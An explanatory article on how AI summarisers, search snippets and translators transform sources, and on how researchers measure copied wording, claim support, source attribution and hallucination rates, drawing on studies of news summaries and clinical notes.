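# Where curation ends and generation begins in AI systems that transform information

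## What is the difference between selecting information and writing it?

Much of what people read on a screen comes from texts other people wrote, by way of software that selects or transforms them. A search engine ranks pages, and a news app picks stories. Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large bodies of it, now go further by shortening, rewording and translating documents and answering questions from them. Each of these tasks begins with a source, meaning the text or texts that a system received or retrieved and that its output is supposed to convey.

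Curation is choosing, ordering and displaying material that others wrote, without rewording it. Generation is producing wording or claims that the material does not contain. Transformations, such as summaries, paraphrases and translations, turn a source into another text meant to convey its content. Some involve no generation, such as a summary made entirely of copied sentences.

### From ranked links to open answers

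Suppose a clinic publishes this note about an imaginary drug: "In one clinic, 30 of 100 patients on drug X improved, against 20 of 100 on placebo. The difference may be due to chance. Two patients on drug X were hospitalised." The table lists eight operations a system could perform on the note, roughly in order of how much the system adds. The outputs are also invented.

| Operation | What the system decides | Possible output |
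|---|---|---|
| Ranked links | Which pages appear, and in what order | A link to the clinic's note, third on the page |
| Snippet | Which passage appears under the link | "In one clinic, 30 of 100 patients on drug X improved, against 20 of 100 …" |
| Extractive summary | Which passages stand for the whole | "30 of 100 patients on drug X improved" |
| Abstractive summary | What matters, and how to word it | "Drug X helps patients improve" |
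| Paraphrase | New wording for all of the content | "At a single clinic, three in ten people taking drug X got better, compared with two in ten on placebo …" |
| Translation | Wording in another language | "In einer Klinik ging es 30 von 100 Patienten mit Medikament X besser …" |
| Synthesis of several sources | How the sources fit together | "Studies of drug X have had mixed results" |
| Open answer | What the question calls for, and what to reply | "Yes, drug X works" |

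With ranked links, every word displayed normally belongs to the publisher. Snippets involve a finer choice, of which text to show from a page. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, the company creates snippets automatically, mainly from the page's content, and may show different ones for different searches. Sometimes it uses a description that the site's owner supplied in the page's code. In either case the words come from the site, and software selects which of them each searcher sees.

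Even ranked links can now contain new wording. *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI*, from heise online, reported that Google had confirmed it was testing AI-generated headlines in its search results. Search Engine Journal described two cases from the technology magazine The Verge. Google shortened one headline, which said that a "cheat on everything" AI tool had not helped the article's writer cheat on anything, to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". The new version used only words from the original but omitted the finding. Another article appeared as "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again", a phrase found nowhere in it. Neither result carried a notice that Google had changed the headline.

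The two main kinds of automatic summary also differ in whether they copy or reword the source. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) defines an extractive summary as fragments taken from the original and an abstractive summary as new text. Paraphrase and translation do not fit neatly into the order of the table. New wording and new claims need separate measures, because a translation may replace every word of its source without adding a claim, while a three-word summary can add a large one.

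A synthesis can make a claim that none of its sources makes. If a second, larger trial of drug X found no benefit, it could describe the two trials' results as "mixed", a description found in neither study. An open answer departs further from its sources, because it answers a question ("Does drug X work?") that the clinic's note may not have settled.

One page often combines several of these operations. Google's search results show AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, alongside ranked links. *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (Schwartz, August 2026) reports that Google had begun to enlarge these answers automatically for some searches, which pushes the ordinary results further down.

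### How a language model writes a summary

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far, and the system picks one. The survey *Generative AI for Cel-Animation* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities at each step, p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on to the last token. When the task is a summary, the tokens so far include the instruction, the source and any of the summary the model has already written.

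The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Suppose the model has written "Drug X". The word "helps" may then be likely because the clinic's note reports improvements, or because the training text was full of sentences in which drugs help patients. The finished sentence looks the same in both cases. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out that most summarisers of the time were trained to reproduce human-written summaries word by word, an objective that does not necessarily reward agreement with the source document.

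Fu and colleagues tested how well models can summarise books from training alone. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 famous books, once given only the title and author, and once given the full text and told to use no prior knowledge of the book. The same two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. On average, the summaries written from the full text scored higher, whichever model wrote them and whichever judged. For a few books, however, the summaries from memory scored higher. This happened with *Ulysses* in most combinations of writer and judge, and with *The Count of Monte Cristo* by a wide margin in some. Because the judges scored completeness, the result is little guide to accuracy, but it does show that a detailed summary of a well-known text is poor evidence that the model relied on the copy it was given.

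Many sources reach a model through a search step. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation. The system first converts each document in a collection into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it too, finds the documents with the closest vectors, and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer as usual. Older retrieval methods match keywords instead, giving more weight to rare words.

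Google's guide for website owners describes a version of this for AI Overviews and for AI Mode, its conversational search. Its ranking systems retrieve pages from the search index, and its AI features use information from those pages to write a response with links. The model may also issue further searches, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these could include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The user typed neither query, so software has shaped the set of sources before it writes the answer. Retrieval adds to what the model learned in training without replacing it, and Sunil and colleagues describe the result as a hybrid of stored and retrieved knowledge.

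### What the drug X note loses and gains

The extract, "30 of 100 patients on drug X improved", adds nothing to the source, but it omits the placebo group, the warning about chance and the two patients who went to hospital. The placebo group is the most important omission, because 20 in 100 patients improved without the drug. Drug X could therefore account for at most 10 improvements in 100, and a gap of that size would appear roughly one time in ten even if the drug did nothing.

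"Drug X helps patients improve" drops all the numbers and adds two claims. "Helps" means that the drug caused the improvement, which the clinic had expressly left open. "Patients" extends the claim from one clinic to patients in general. "Yes, drug X works" makes the same two additions and also gives a verdict to someone who may be deciding whether to take the drug. It is the shortest of the three versions, so the length of a system's output is a poor measure of how much the system has claimed.

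### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

Faithfulness is an output's agreement with its source, and factuality is its agreement with the world. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) stress in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* that an output can lack either one whether or not it has the other. If the clinic miscounted and only 25 patients improved, the extract is faithful but false. If later trials prove that drug X is effective, "Yes, drug X works" is true but still unfaithful to this note.

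*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), following earlier work, notes that checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, whereas a test for hallucination can compare the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use. For a summary, that evidence is the source.

Gogoulou and colleagues make the comparison using entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For paraphrase and translation, they count an output as a hallucination when its source does not entail it. Given the source "it is cold and wet", both "it is cold and windy" and "it is not cold and wet" are hallucinations. "It is cold" is an imperfect paraphrase but not a hallucination. Additions and contradictions therefore fail the test, while omissions pass. The drug X extract also passes, although a patient should conclude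 little from it. An omission like this can mislead through framing, which an entailment test does not measure.

Some hallucinations contradict the source, while others are merely unsupported by it. "No patient on drug X was hospitalised" contradicts the clinic's note. "Drug X comes as a tablet" may well be true, but the note contains no evidence either way. Researchers usually call the two types intrinsic and extrinsic, but they disagree on what the labels mean.

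Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from. They call an error an intrinsic hallucination when it misuses material from the document. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" after reading an article that mentioned both Khan and the mayoralty but never said he had held the office. An extrinsic hallucination brings in material from elsewhere, as when a summary correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016 although the article gave no year. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) instead uses "intrinsic" only for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for additions that cannot be verified against it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines extrinsic hallucinations as those inconsistent with the model's training data.

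"Drug X helps patients improve" is intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition because it distorts the note's own findings, but extrinsic under the 2025 survey's definition because the note leaves the drug's effect open and does not deny it. Error rates from studies that use these terms cannot be compared until someone has checked the definitions. "Contradicted" and "unsupported" are plainer terms and less likely to cause confusion.

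The correct "2016" also raises the question of whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues argued that an addition is acceptable if it is factual and improves the summary, because people who write summaries also draw on background knowledge. They acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus. Their argument is good when the reader wants to learn about the election, but much weaker when the reader wants to know what the article contained, because summaries seldom show which details came from the source.

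### Who is speaking?

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the word "speaker" conflates several roles. The animator utters the words. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but someone who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator.

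Everyday reported speech splits these roles between people. In an example from *Interactive Footing* (2007), Ann tells a story in which she quotes her husband, Don. Ann animates the quoted phrase, but Don is its author, and she holds him accountable for it in her story. In quoting him, she also takes a stance toward what he did by saying it.

A search engine that displays a link and a snippet acts as Ann does when she quotes. It is the animator, and the clinic remains author and principal. An abstractive summariser splits the author's role. Goffman's author selects both the sentiments and the words, but here the clinic chose most of the content and the software chose the wording. With "Drug X helps patients improve", the software also changed the content. A reader who sees that sentence above a link to the clinic will probably take the clinic to be its principal, but the clinic never held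 that position, and it is unclear who else does.

*Authorship and ChatGPT* (van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) argues that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert anything, has no beliefs or intentions, and cannot take responsibility for its texts. This notion of authorship requires much more than Goffman's and includes much of what he assigned to the principal. The argument is therefore relevant to whether software could be the principal, but one can accept it and still hold that the software chose the words.

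*Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) adapts Goffman's roles. It renames his author the "designer", who works out how to say something without owning the ideas, and it allows several parties to share a role. It concludes that in academic publishing, AI can do much of the designing while the scholar who submits the work remains its principal. This depends on a person reading the text and taking responsibility for it before anyone else sees it, which usually doesn't happen when an AI system produces a summary as soon as someone types a question.

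Selection alone can add a new principal. O'Driscoll and McGreal give the example of the BBC, which on legal advice cut a phrase about a corrupt president from its broadcast of a 2025 lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman. They regard the BBC as sharing responsibility for the broadcast version, although it wrote none of the words.

### Origin, responsibility and effect

Disputes about AI summaries often treat three questions as one, though each needs different evidence. One is where the words and claims came from. Comparing the output with its source mostly answers this question. It shows that the whole drug X extract came from the clinic, but the verdict in "Yes, drug X works" did not.

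Responsibility for the words depends on rules and roles, so comparing texts cannot settle it. O'Driscoll and McGreal recall that when *Lady Chatterley's Lover* went on trial for obscenity, the defendant was its publisher, Penguin Books, not the novelist. A company can likewise be responsible for material it only passed on, and a system can produce a sentence for which nobody has accepted responsibility.

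What caused a reader's belief is a separate question. Someone who reads "30 of 100 patients on drug X improved" may conclude that the drug works. Every word of the extract is the clinic's, but leaving out the placebo group may have led the reader to that conclusion. The reader may also have believed it already, or may have been someone who would have skimmed the full note and made the same mistake. To tell these explanations apart, one has to compare what readers of the extract believe with what similar people believe after reading the full note, or after reading nothing.

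## How can we measure how much of an output came from its source?

Researchers compare a text with its source in three main ways. They count the words the two share, test whether the source supports each claim, or delete part of the source and see whether the system would still write the same thing. These methods often give different results. A summary can copy every word from its source and still be false, and a model can write a well-supported sentence that it would have written even without the source.

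### Copied wording

The simplest measure is the share of word sequences in the output that do not occur in the source. Researchers call sequences of n words "n-grams", and those missing from the source "novel n-grams". In "Drug X helps patients improve", two of the five words are new ("helps" and "improve", since the clinic wrote "improved"), and so are three of the four word pairs.

In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) object that this share ignores the length of the source. A 20-word summary in which half the words are new gets the same score whether it condenses 100 words or 10,000. Their alternative multiplies the cube of the new-word share by the harmonic mean of the two lengths. But for that 20-word summary, increasing the source from 100 words to 10,000 raises the score by only about 20%.

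Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, collected 1.3 million news articles with summaries from the publishers' own newsrooms, and defined two measures that later studies have adopted. A program reads the summary from its first word. At each point it looks for the longest run of words that also occurs in the article, marks that run as a copied fragment and continues after it. Words with no match count as new. If |f| is the length of a fragment and |S| the length of the summary, both in words, then

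coverage = Σ |f| / |S|

density = Σ |f|² / |S|

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the number of words in the summary, so it is higher when the copied fragments are longer. The drug X extract is a single fragment of eight words, so its coverage is 8/8 = 1 and its density is 64/8 = 8. "Drug X helps patients improve" contains the fragments "drug X" and "patients", so its coverage is (2 + 1)/5 = 0.6 and its density is (4 + 1)/5 = 1. The table adds three more outputs, one of which is a new and false sentence.

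| Output | Coverage | Density | Relation to the clinic's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 of 100 patients on drug X improved" | 1 | 8 | Accurate, but omits the placebo group |
| "30 of 100 patients on drug X were hospitalised" | 1 | 5.9 | False: the clinic reported two |
| "Drug X helps patients improve" | 0.6 | 1 | Adds a causal claim and a general one |
| "Yes, drug X works" | 0.5 | 1 | Adds a verdict |
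| "In einer Klinik ging es 30 von 100 Patienten mit Medikament X besser" | 0.3 | 0.3 | Adds nothing |

The false sentence about hospital stays joins two pieces of the clinic's wording. Grusky and colleagues warned that copied words in a new order can convey ideas that the article does not contain. They introduced density partly for that reason, and here it falls from 8 to 5.9. But it stays far above the density of the German translation, which adds no claims. The extract gets the highest possible coverage despite its misleading omission.

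New wording can also be an error. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) found that its weaker summariser produced more novel n-grams than its better one, but the count included wrongly copied words and fabrications. Current models tend to stay close to the source's vocabulary. In *Not too long do read* (2025), a comparison of very short summaries of scientific abstracts, human writers used a larger share of novel n-grams than every language model tested.

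Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, argue that n-gram measures miss how a text relates to its source in meaning, and propose a scale based on entailment instead. A paraphrase and its source entail each other. An "entailed" output may drop information or combine steps of reasoning, but adds no claims. An "abstractive" output may go beyond the passages it cites. On this scale, the German sentence is a paraphrase of the part it translates, and "Drug X helps patients improve" is abstractive. Placing an output on the scale requires checking its claims against the source.

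### Support for each claim

The usual procedure splits an output into sentences or smaller claims and uses a checking model to decide whether the source entails each one. The score is the share of claims that pass. For example, "Drug X helps patients improve" fails if the source shows only that patients improved while taking the drug.

Checking models work in several ways. SummaC and AlignScore use natural language inference, the task of recognising whether one text entails another. Other checkers generate questions from one text and test whether the other yields the same answers. The newest approach gives a large language model the source and the claim and asks whether the source supports the claim.

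*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compared such checkers with human judgements of 2,025 summaries. Nine models wrote the summaries from nine kinds of text, including news, medical papers and meetings, and the researchers chose texts likely to provoke errors. SummaC's scores correlated negatively with the human scores for seven of the nine kinds of text. AlignScore's correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4-turbo, judging sentence by sentence, reached 0.38 to 0.63. A method that split the summaries further, into individual facts, did no better than chance, because the splitting often produced overlapping or incorrect facts.

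In the same study, human annotators rejected 19% of the errors that a language model had flagged and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it had passed. The 2.6% is more serious because there were far fewer real errors than sound sentences. The model caught 1,663 errors and missed 578, about a quarter of those the annotators recognised. It may have missed more, because the annotators saw its verdicts and reasons while they worked. This greatly improved their agreement with each other but could also have biased them towards the model's view.

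Newer models do better, at least on ordinary news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label each sentence of a summary as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The model's labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. Two people who independently labelled 269 of those sentences agreed on only 87% before settling their differences. Part of the improvement over GPT-4-turbo probably comes from easier material, because nobody had selected these articles for difficulty.

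Once a checker agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, the human labels limit what a test can show. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested systems that check claims against retrieved evidence and traced most failures to problems in the annotations. It concluded that a gap of less than five percentage points between two systems may be noise. *Averaging Bias* (2026) had an annotator re-examine 100 summaries from four benchmarks, sentence by sentence. In one benchmark, 54% of the sentences were too unclear or fragmentary to label.

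Scores from different checkers are not interchangeable. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) scored GPT-5's summaries on eight datasets with both SummaC and AlignScore. SummaC averaged 34.5 out of 100, and AlignScore averaged 72.9. On a set of book summaries, SummaC gave 27 and AlignScore 99. Neither checker's score is the percentage of sentences that are faithful.

Copied text is a simple test of a checker, because a source entails its own sentences. *SinBrief* (2026), a study of legal documents in Sinhala, included systems that only copied sentences. Two of them received unexpectedly low SummaC scores, and the best reworded summaries scored higher than any of the copied ones. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes how checkers also fail on equal quantities written in different forms. The drug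 X paraphrase, which turned "30 of 100" into "three in ten", is a mild case of this problem.

A language model used as the checker also draws on its own stored knowledge, which *Task Matters* (2025) warns may systematically bias its verdicts. If the model's training data included later trials in which drug X succeeded, it might pass "Yes, drug X works" even though the clinic's note does not support it.

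Even a perfect checker would mark down some useful writing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) examined general-audience summaries of research papers. When the checker had access only to the paper, the human-written summaries scored below those of all five models tested. When it also had access to the web, the order reversed, because the human writers had added background that was true but absent from the paper.

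Entailment tests also miss omissions, as the drug X extract shows. *SAUCE* (2026), a method for evaluating summaries of conversations, also extracts the most important facts from the source and measures how many of them the summary contains. Suppose the most important facts in the clinic's note are the result on the drug, the result on placebo, the warning about chance and the two hospital stays. The extract would pass the test for unsupported claims but contain only one of these four facts.

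The hard part is choosing the list of facts. A language model often finds more than 100 facts in a ten-minute recording, so *SAUCE* asks only for the most important ones, and repeats the request five times because the answers vary. The extract would score better if the list left out the placebo group.

### Use of the source

A model that had seen the clinic's results in training might write "30 of 100 patients on drug X improved" without using the copy it was given. The sentence would still count as coming from the source under both word counts and entailment tests. Researchers have to look at how the model produced the text to find out whether the source affected it.

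One older design contained an explicit weight between writing and copying. The pointer-generator network of See and colleagues calculated the probability of each next word w as

P(w) = p_gen P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) Σ aᵢ

where the sum runs over every position i at which w occurs in the source. P_vocab is a set of probabilities over a fixed vocabulary. Each aᵢ is the attention on one source word, and all the attention weights together add up to one. The network calculated p_gen, a number between 0 and 1, afresh for every word. Suppose p_gen is 0.2, and "improved" has a vocabulary probability of 0.1 and attention of 0.5. Its total probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42, nearly all of it from copying. "Helps" does not occur in the clinic's note, so only the vocabulary term can produce it.

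On test articles, p_gen averaged 0.17, and 35% of the summary sentences were whole sentences from the article, compared with 1.3% in human-written summaries. But p_gen did not measure how much of the content came from the source. It was highest at the beginnings of sentences, where copied fragments joined, and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short. The network also used the source to calculate P_vocab, so it could express the article's content in new words, such as writing "beat" when the article used "victorious" and "win".

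Today's language models have no separate term for copying in their next-token probabilities. Some researchers have looked for a substitute among the attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads seemed to favour the input, while others seemed to favour the model's stored knowledge. However, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the input and stored knowledge changes slightly.

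The alternative is to experiment on the input. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that cause a model to produce it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence may be the cause of a claim it does not support. The most direct test deletes one sentence at a time. The score for sentence i is

sᵢ = log p(output | whole source) − log p(output | source without sentence i)

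Suppose a model gives "Drug X helps patients improve" a probability of 0.20 after reading a whole note, and 0.02 after reading the note without the sentence that reports the results. The score is the natural log of 0.20/0.02, or about 2.3. The sentence strongly influenced the claim but does not entail it. If the model had learned in training that drug X works, the probability might fall only to 0.18 without that sentence, for a score of about 0.1.

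This test requires running the model again for every sentence, which takes a lot of compute for long sources. ContextCite instead deletes random sets of sentences and records the probability of the original output each time. It then fits a linear equation that predicts this probability (on a log-odds scale) from which sentences are present, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, this can work with few runs. In one example, 32 were enough for a source of 98 sentences. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs can approximate all the single-sentence scores at once.

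Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of deleting parts of the source better than attention weights did. Attention weights came close for one model but did poorly for another, so they are an unreliable guide. In a separate test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the source, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

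Telling the source apart from memory is harder. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion scores can do it, using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Deleting one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. Deleting the entire context scored 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.51. The paper's explanation is that if another passage or the model's memory can supply the same fact, deleting the passage the model used changes little.

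These results are consistent with the earlier ones. The 2024 study mostly checked whether the scores predict what happens after a deletion, which is what ContextCite estimates. A large drop is good evidence that the source mattered, but a small drop is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the passage or had the same information elsewhere.

Methods that sort claims into "source" and "memory" have to decide where to put a fact that the model both remembered and retrieved. *CiteEval* (2025) counts such a fact as retrieved, because it counts a sentence as the model's own knowledge only if nobody could find or infer it from the question, the retrieved passages or the rest of the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) converts positive deletion scores into shares of the total, and treats a passage as used if its share is at least average. Because the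 shares add up to one, at least one passage will count as used whenever any score is positive, even if deleting it hardly changes the output.

### Does rewording make a summary less faithful?

If copying is safer than rewording, a system could raise its faithfulness score just by copying more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues tested this in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) with BART, a small language model of the time. They sorted training examples into four groups by coverage and trained a separate summariser on each. Human judges then rated the summaries of 200 articles. In a dataset of news headlines, average coverage rose from 50% for the group that copied least to 87% for the one that copied most, and the faithfulness rating rose from 72% to 89%. A set of how-to articles showed the same pattern.

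Two published methods for improving faithfulness got most of their gains from extra copying, but faithful summaries did not always require it. When the researchers used the human ratings to pick the most reworded faithful summary from the four available for each article, the resulting headlines were 98% faithful with a coverage of only 64%. The models could usually reword faithfully, but no single model did so reliably.

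In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) varied how much a single trained model copied. They multiplied a summary's probability by 2^(−|f|²/h²) for each copied fragment f. With h set to 4, a four-word fragment halves the probability and an eight-word fragment, such as the drug X extract, divides it by 16. They collected human judgements on 10,200 summaries. For a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of faithful sentences fell from 95% with the most copying to 77% with the least.

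Training data mattered as well. When both models reworded their sources to the same degree, the one trained on CNN and Daily Mail data was faithful 84% of the time, and the one trained on the BBC dataset XSum was faithful 57% of the time. Human-written XSum summaries often contain details missing from the articles, so a model that learns to imitate them also learns to add details that aren't in its source.

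The evidence on later models is mixed. Lee and colleagues found a correlation between rewording and faithfulness of −0.24 for small fine-tuned models, −0.14 for open language models, and 0.05 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1, the last of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the commercial models were faithful in more than 96% of sentences, and with so few errors a weak relationship would be hard to detect.

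Other studies still find that copying helps. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) compared several models' answers to 839 questions with supplied passages, and found fewer hallucinations where coverage and density were higher. *BLooP* (2026) changed how language models choose their next words so that the models copied more from the source. The summaries contained fewer new word sequences and were more faithful, according to both human judges and automatic measures. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between models because only the pressure to copy changed.

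How much a summary rewords its source is different from how general its statements are. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that in book summaries by GPT-4o, Claude and Llama 3.1, broad statements were about as likely to be hallucinated as statements about details. Making a model copy more can therefore still reduce errors, but among strong models the amount of new wording is a poor guide to which summaries are wrong.

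## How often do AI summaries say things the source does not?

Published estimates range from about one sentence in seventy to nearly four summaries in five. Summarisers have improved since 2020, but much of the range arises because studies use different documents, judges and definitions of an error.

### Early summarisers

Maynez and colleagues took 500 random articles from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by BBC journalists. Four systems also summarised each article, making 2,500 summaries in total. Three annotators compared each summary with its article and marked any words the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if it had at least one word that all three had marked.

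By this measure, the four systems hallucinated in 73% to 79% of their summaries. The journalists did so in 77% of theirs, because an XSum summary is the article's introductory sentence and often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The gap was wider for misuse of the article's own material, which occurred in 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries and 7% of the journalists'.

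Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were true. BERTS2S, a system that had learned from a large body of general text before its training on summaries, did best. All three annotators judged 7.8% of its summaries to be unfaithful but true, about one in nine of its unfaithful summaries. The figure for the other systems was 2.6% to 5.4%. The researchers presumed the journalists' sentences were true and did not check them.

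### Newer models on short and long documents

In *FaithBench* (2024), Bao, Li and colleagues had people, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, label summaries by ten language models. The 66 source passages were typically between 106 and 380 words long. The researchers chose passages whose summaries automatic checkers had disagreed about, and some passages mixed facts about two people in the same profession to provoke errors.

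The annotators sorted hallucinations into three groups. "Benign" hallucinations were unsupported by the passage but true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept. "Questionable" ones were cases on which people could disagree, and the rest were "unwanted". The table shows how the share of summaries counted as hallucinated changes as the definition widens.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
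|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

The widest definition adds 35 percentage points to Claude's rate and puts GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead of GPT-4o. Bao and colleagues warn that these rates apply only to difficult cases. Before the annotators discussed their answers, their agreement on the labels was also sometimes no better than chance.

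Later benchmarks have focused on better ways to detect hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gives a model judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled in other summaries of the same article. The judge agrees with human verdicts notably more often than earlier automatic methods do. But *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) found that models were still worse at detecting hallucinations in summaries of dialogue than in answers to questions. Models also detected incorrect entities, such as wrong names, more easily than false relations or hallucinations that affected a whole sentence.

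The company Vectara runs a leaderboard that covers many more models. It also sells software to detect and correct hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and several of FaithBench's authors worked there. The current leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own checking model then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Refusals to summarise do not count.

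When Vectara launched this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. According to CodingFleet (2026), the leaderboard's May 2026 figures were 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The leaderboard did not yet have scores for some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

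Oddly, some of the most capable models do worse than a small, cheap one. They may draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids, or add more background. A checker with only two verdicts has no equivalent of FaithBench's "benign" label, so it may count a harmless addition as an error.

The effect of length is also hard to isolate. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) gave GPT-4 a hallucination rate of only 3.0%, but the company has since changed both the documents and the prompt. Within the new set, it reports that rates generally rise with article length and are consistently higher for complex texts, such as technical manuals, than for simple ones.

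### Clinical notes

Leaving something out of a medical record can be as harmful as inventing it, so studies of clinical notes often count the two separately. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using different prompts and procedures to produce 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

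| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

There were nine omissions for every invention. The percentages differ by a factor of only a little over two because omissions were measured against the transcripts, which were almost four times as long as the notes used to measure inventions. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an invention was more likely to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one.

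GPT-4 produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes when given one ordinary prompt, and 54 when it first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. Notes written by clinicians had slightly more invented statements than the model's notes but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes.

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a newer trial, a ten-week pilot in a working hospital in which 11 physicians received drafts every morning. In feedback on 100 summaries, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The hallucination rate would probably be higher under the usual research definition, which also includes statements that contradict the record. One physician thought an omission was likely to cause moderate harm. The draft mentioned a switch to oral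 antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished the original course and was taking the new drugs to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers judged that this summary posed no risk.

Other studies also found more omissions than inventions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2025 study that found one invention and six omissions in 50 notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians reported missing information more often than hallucinations. But one hallucination changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe".

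### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Source documents | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | BBC news articles | Three annotators | Summaries with a word that all three call unsupported | 73–79% |
| Bao and colleagues | Short passages chosen for difficulty | Mostly specialists | Summaries with an unwanted hallucination | 39–74% |
| Vectara | Articles of up to 32,000 tokens | Vectara's own model | Summaries that score below 0.5 | 3.3% for the best model, over 10% for several others |
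| Asgari and colleagues | Mock medical consultations | Doctors | Sentences without evidence in the transcript | 1.47% |
| Stanford | Hospital records | Physicians using the drafts | Summaries reported to contain a hallucination | 2% |

An error rate can be many times higher when counted per summary rather than per sentence. If 4% of sentences contain an error and errors are independent, 18% of five-sentence summaries will contain at least one. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences, so their 1.47% error rate per sentence could mean errors in more than a third of the notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites hallucination rates in medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%.

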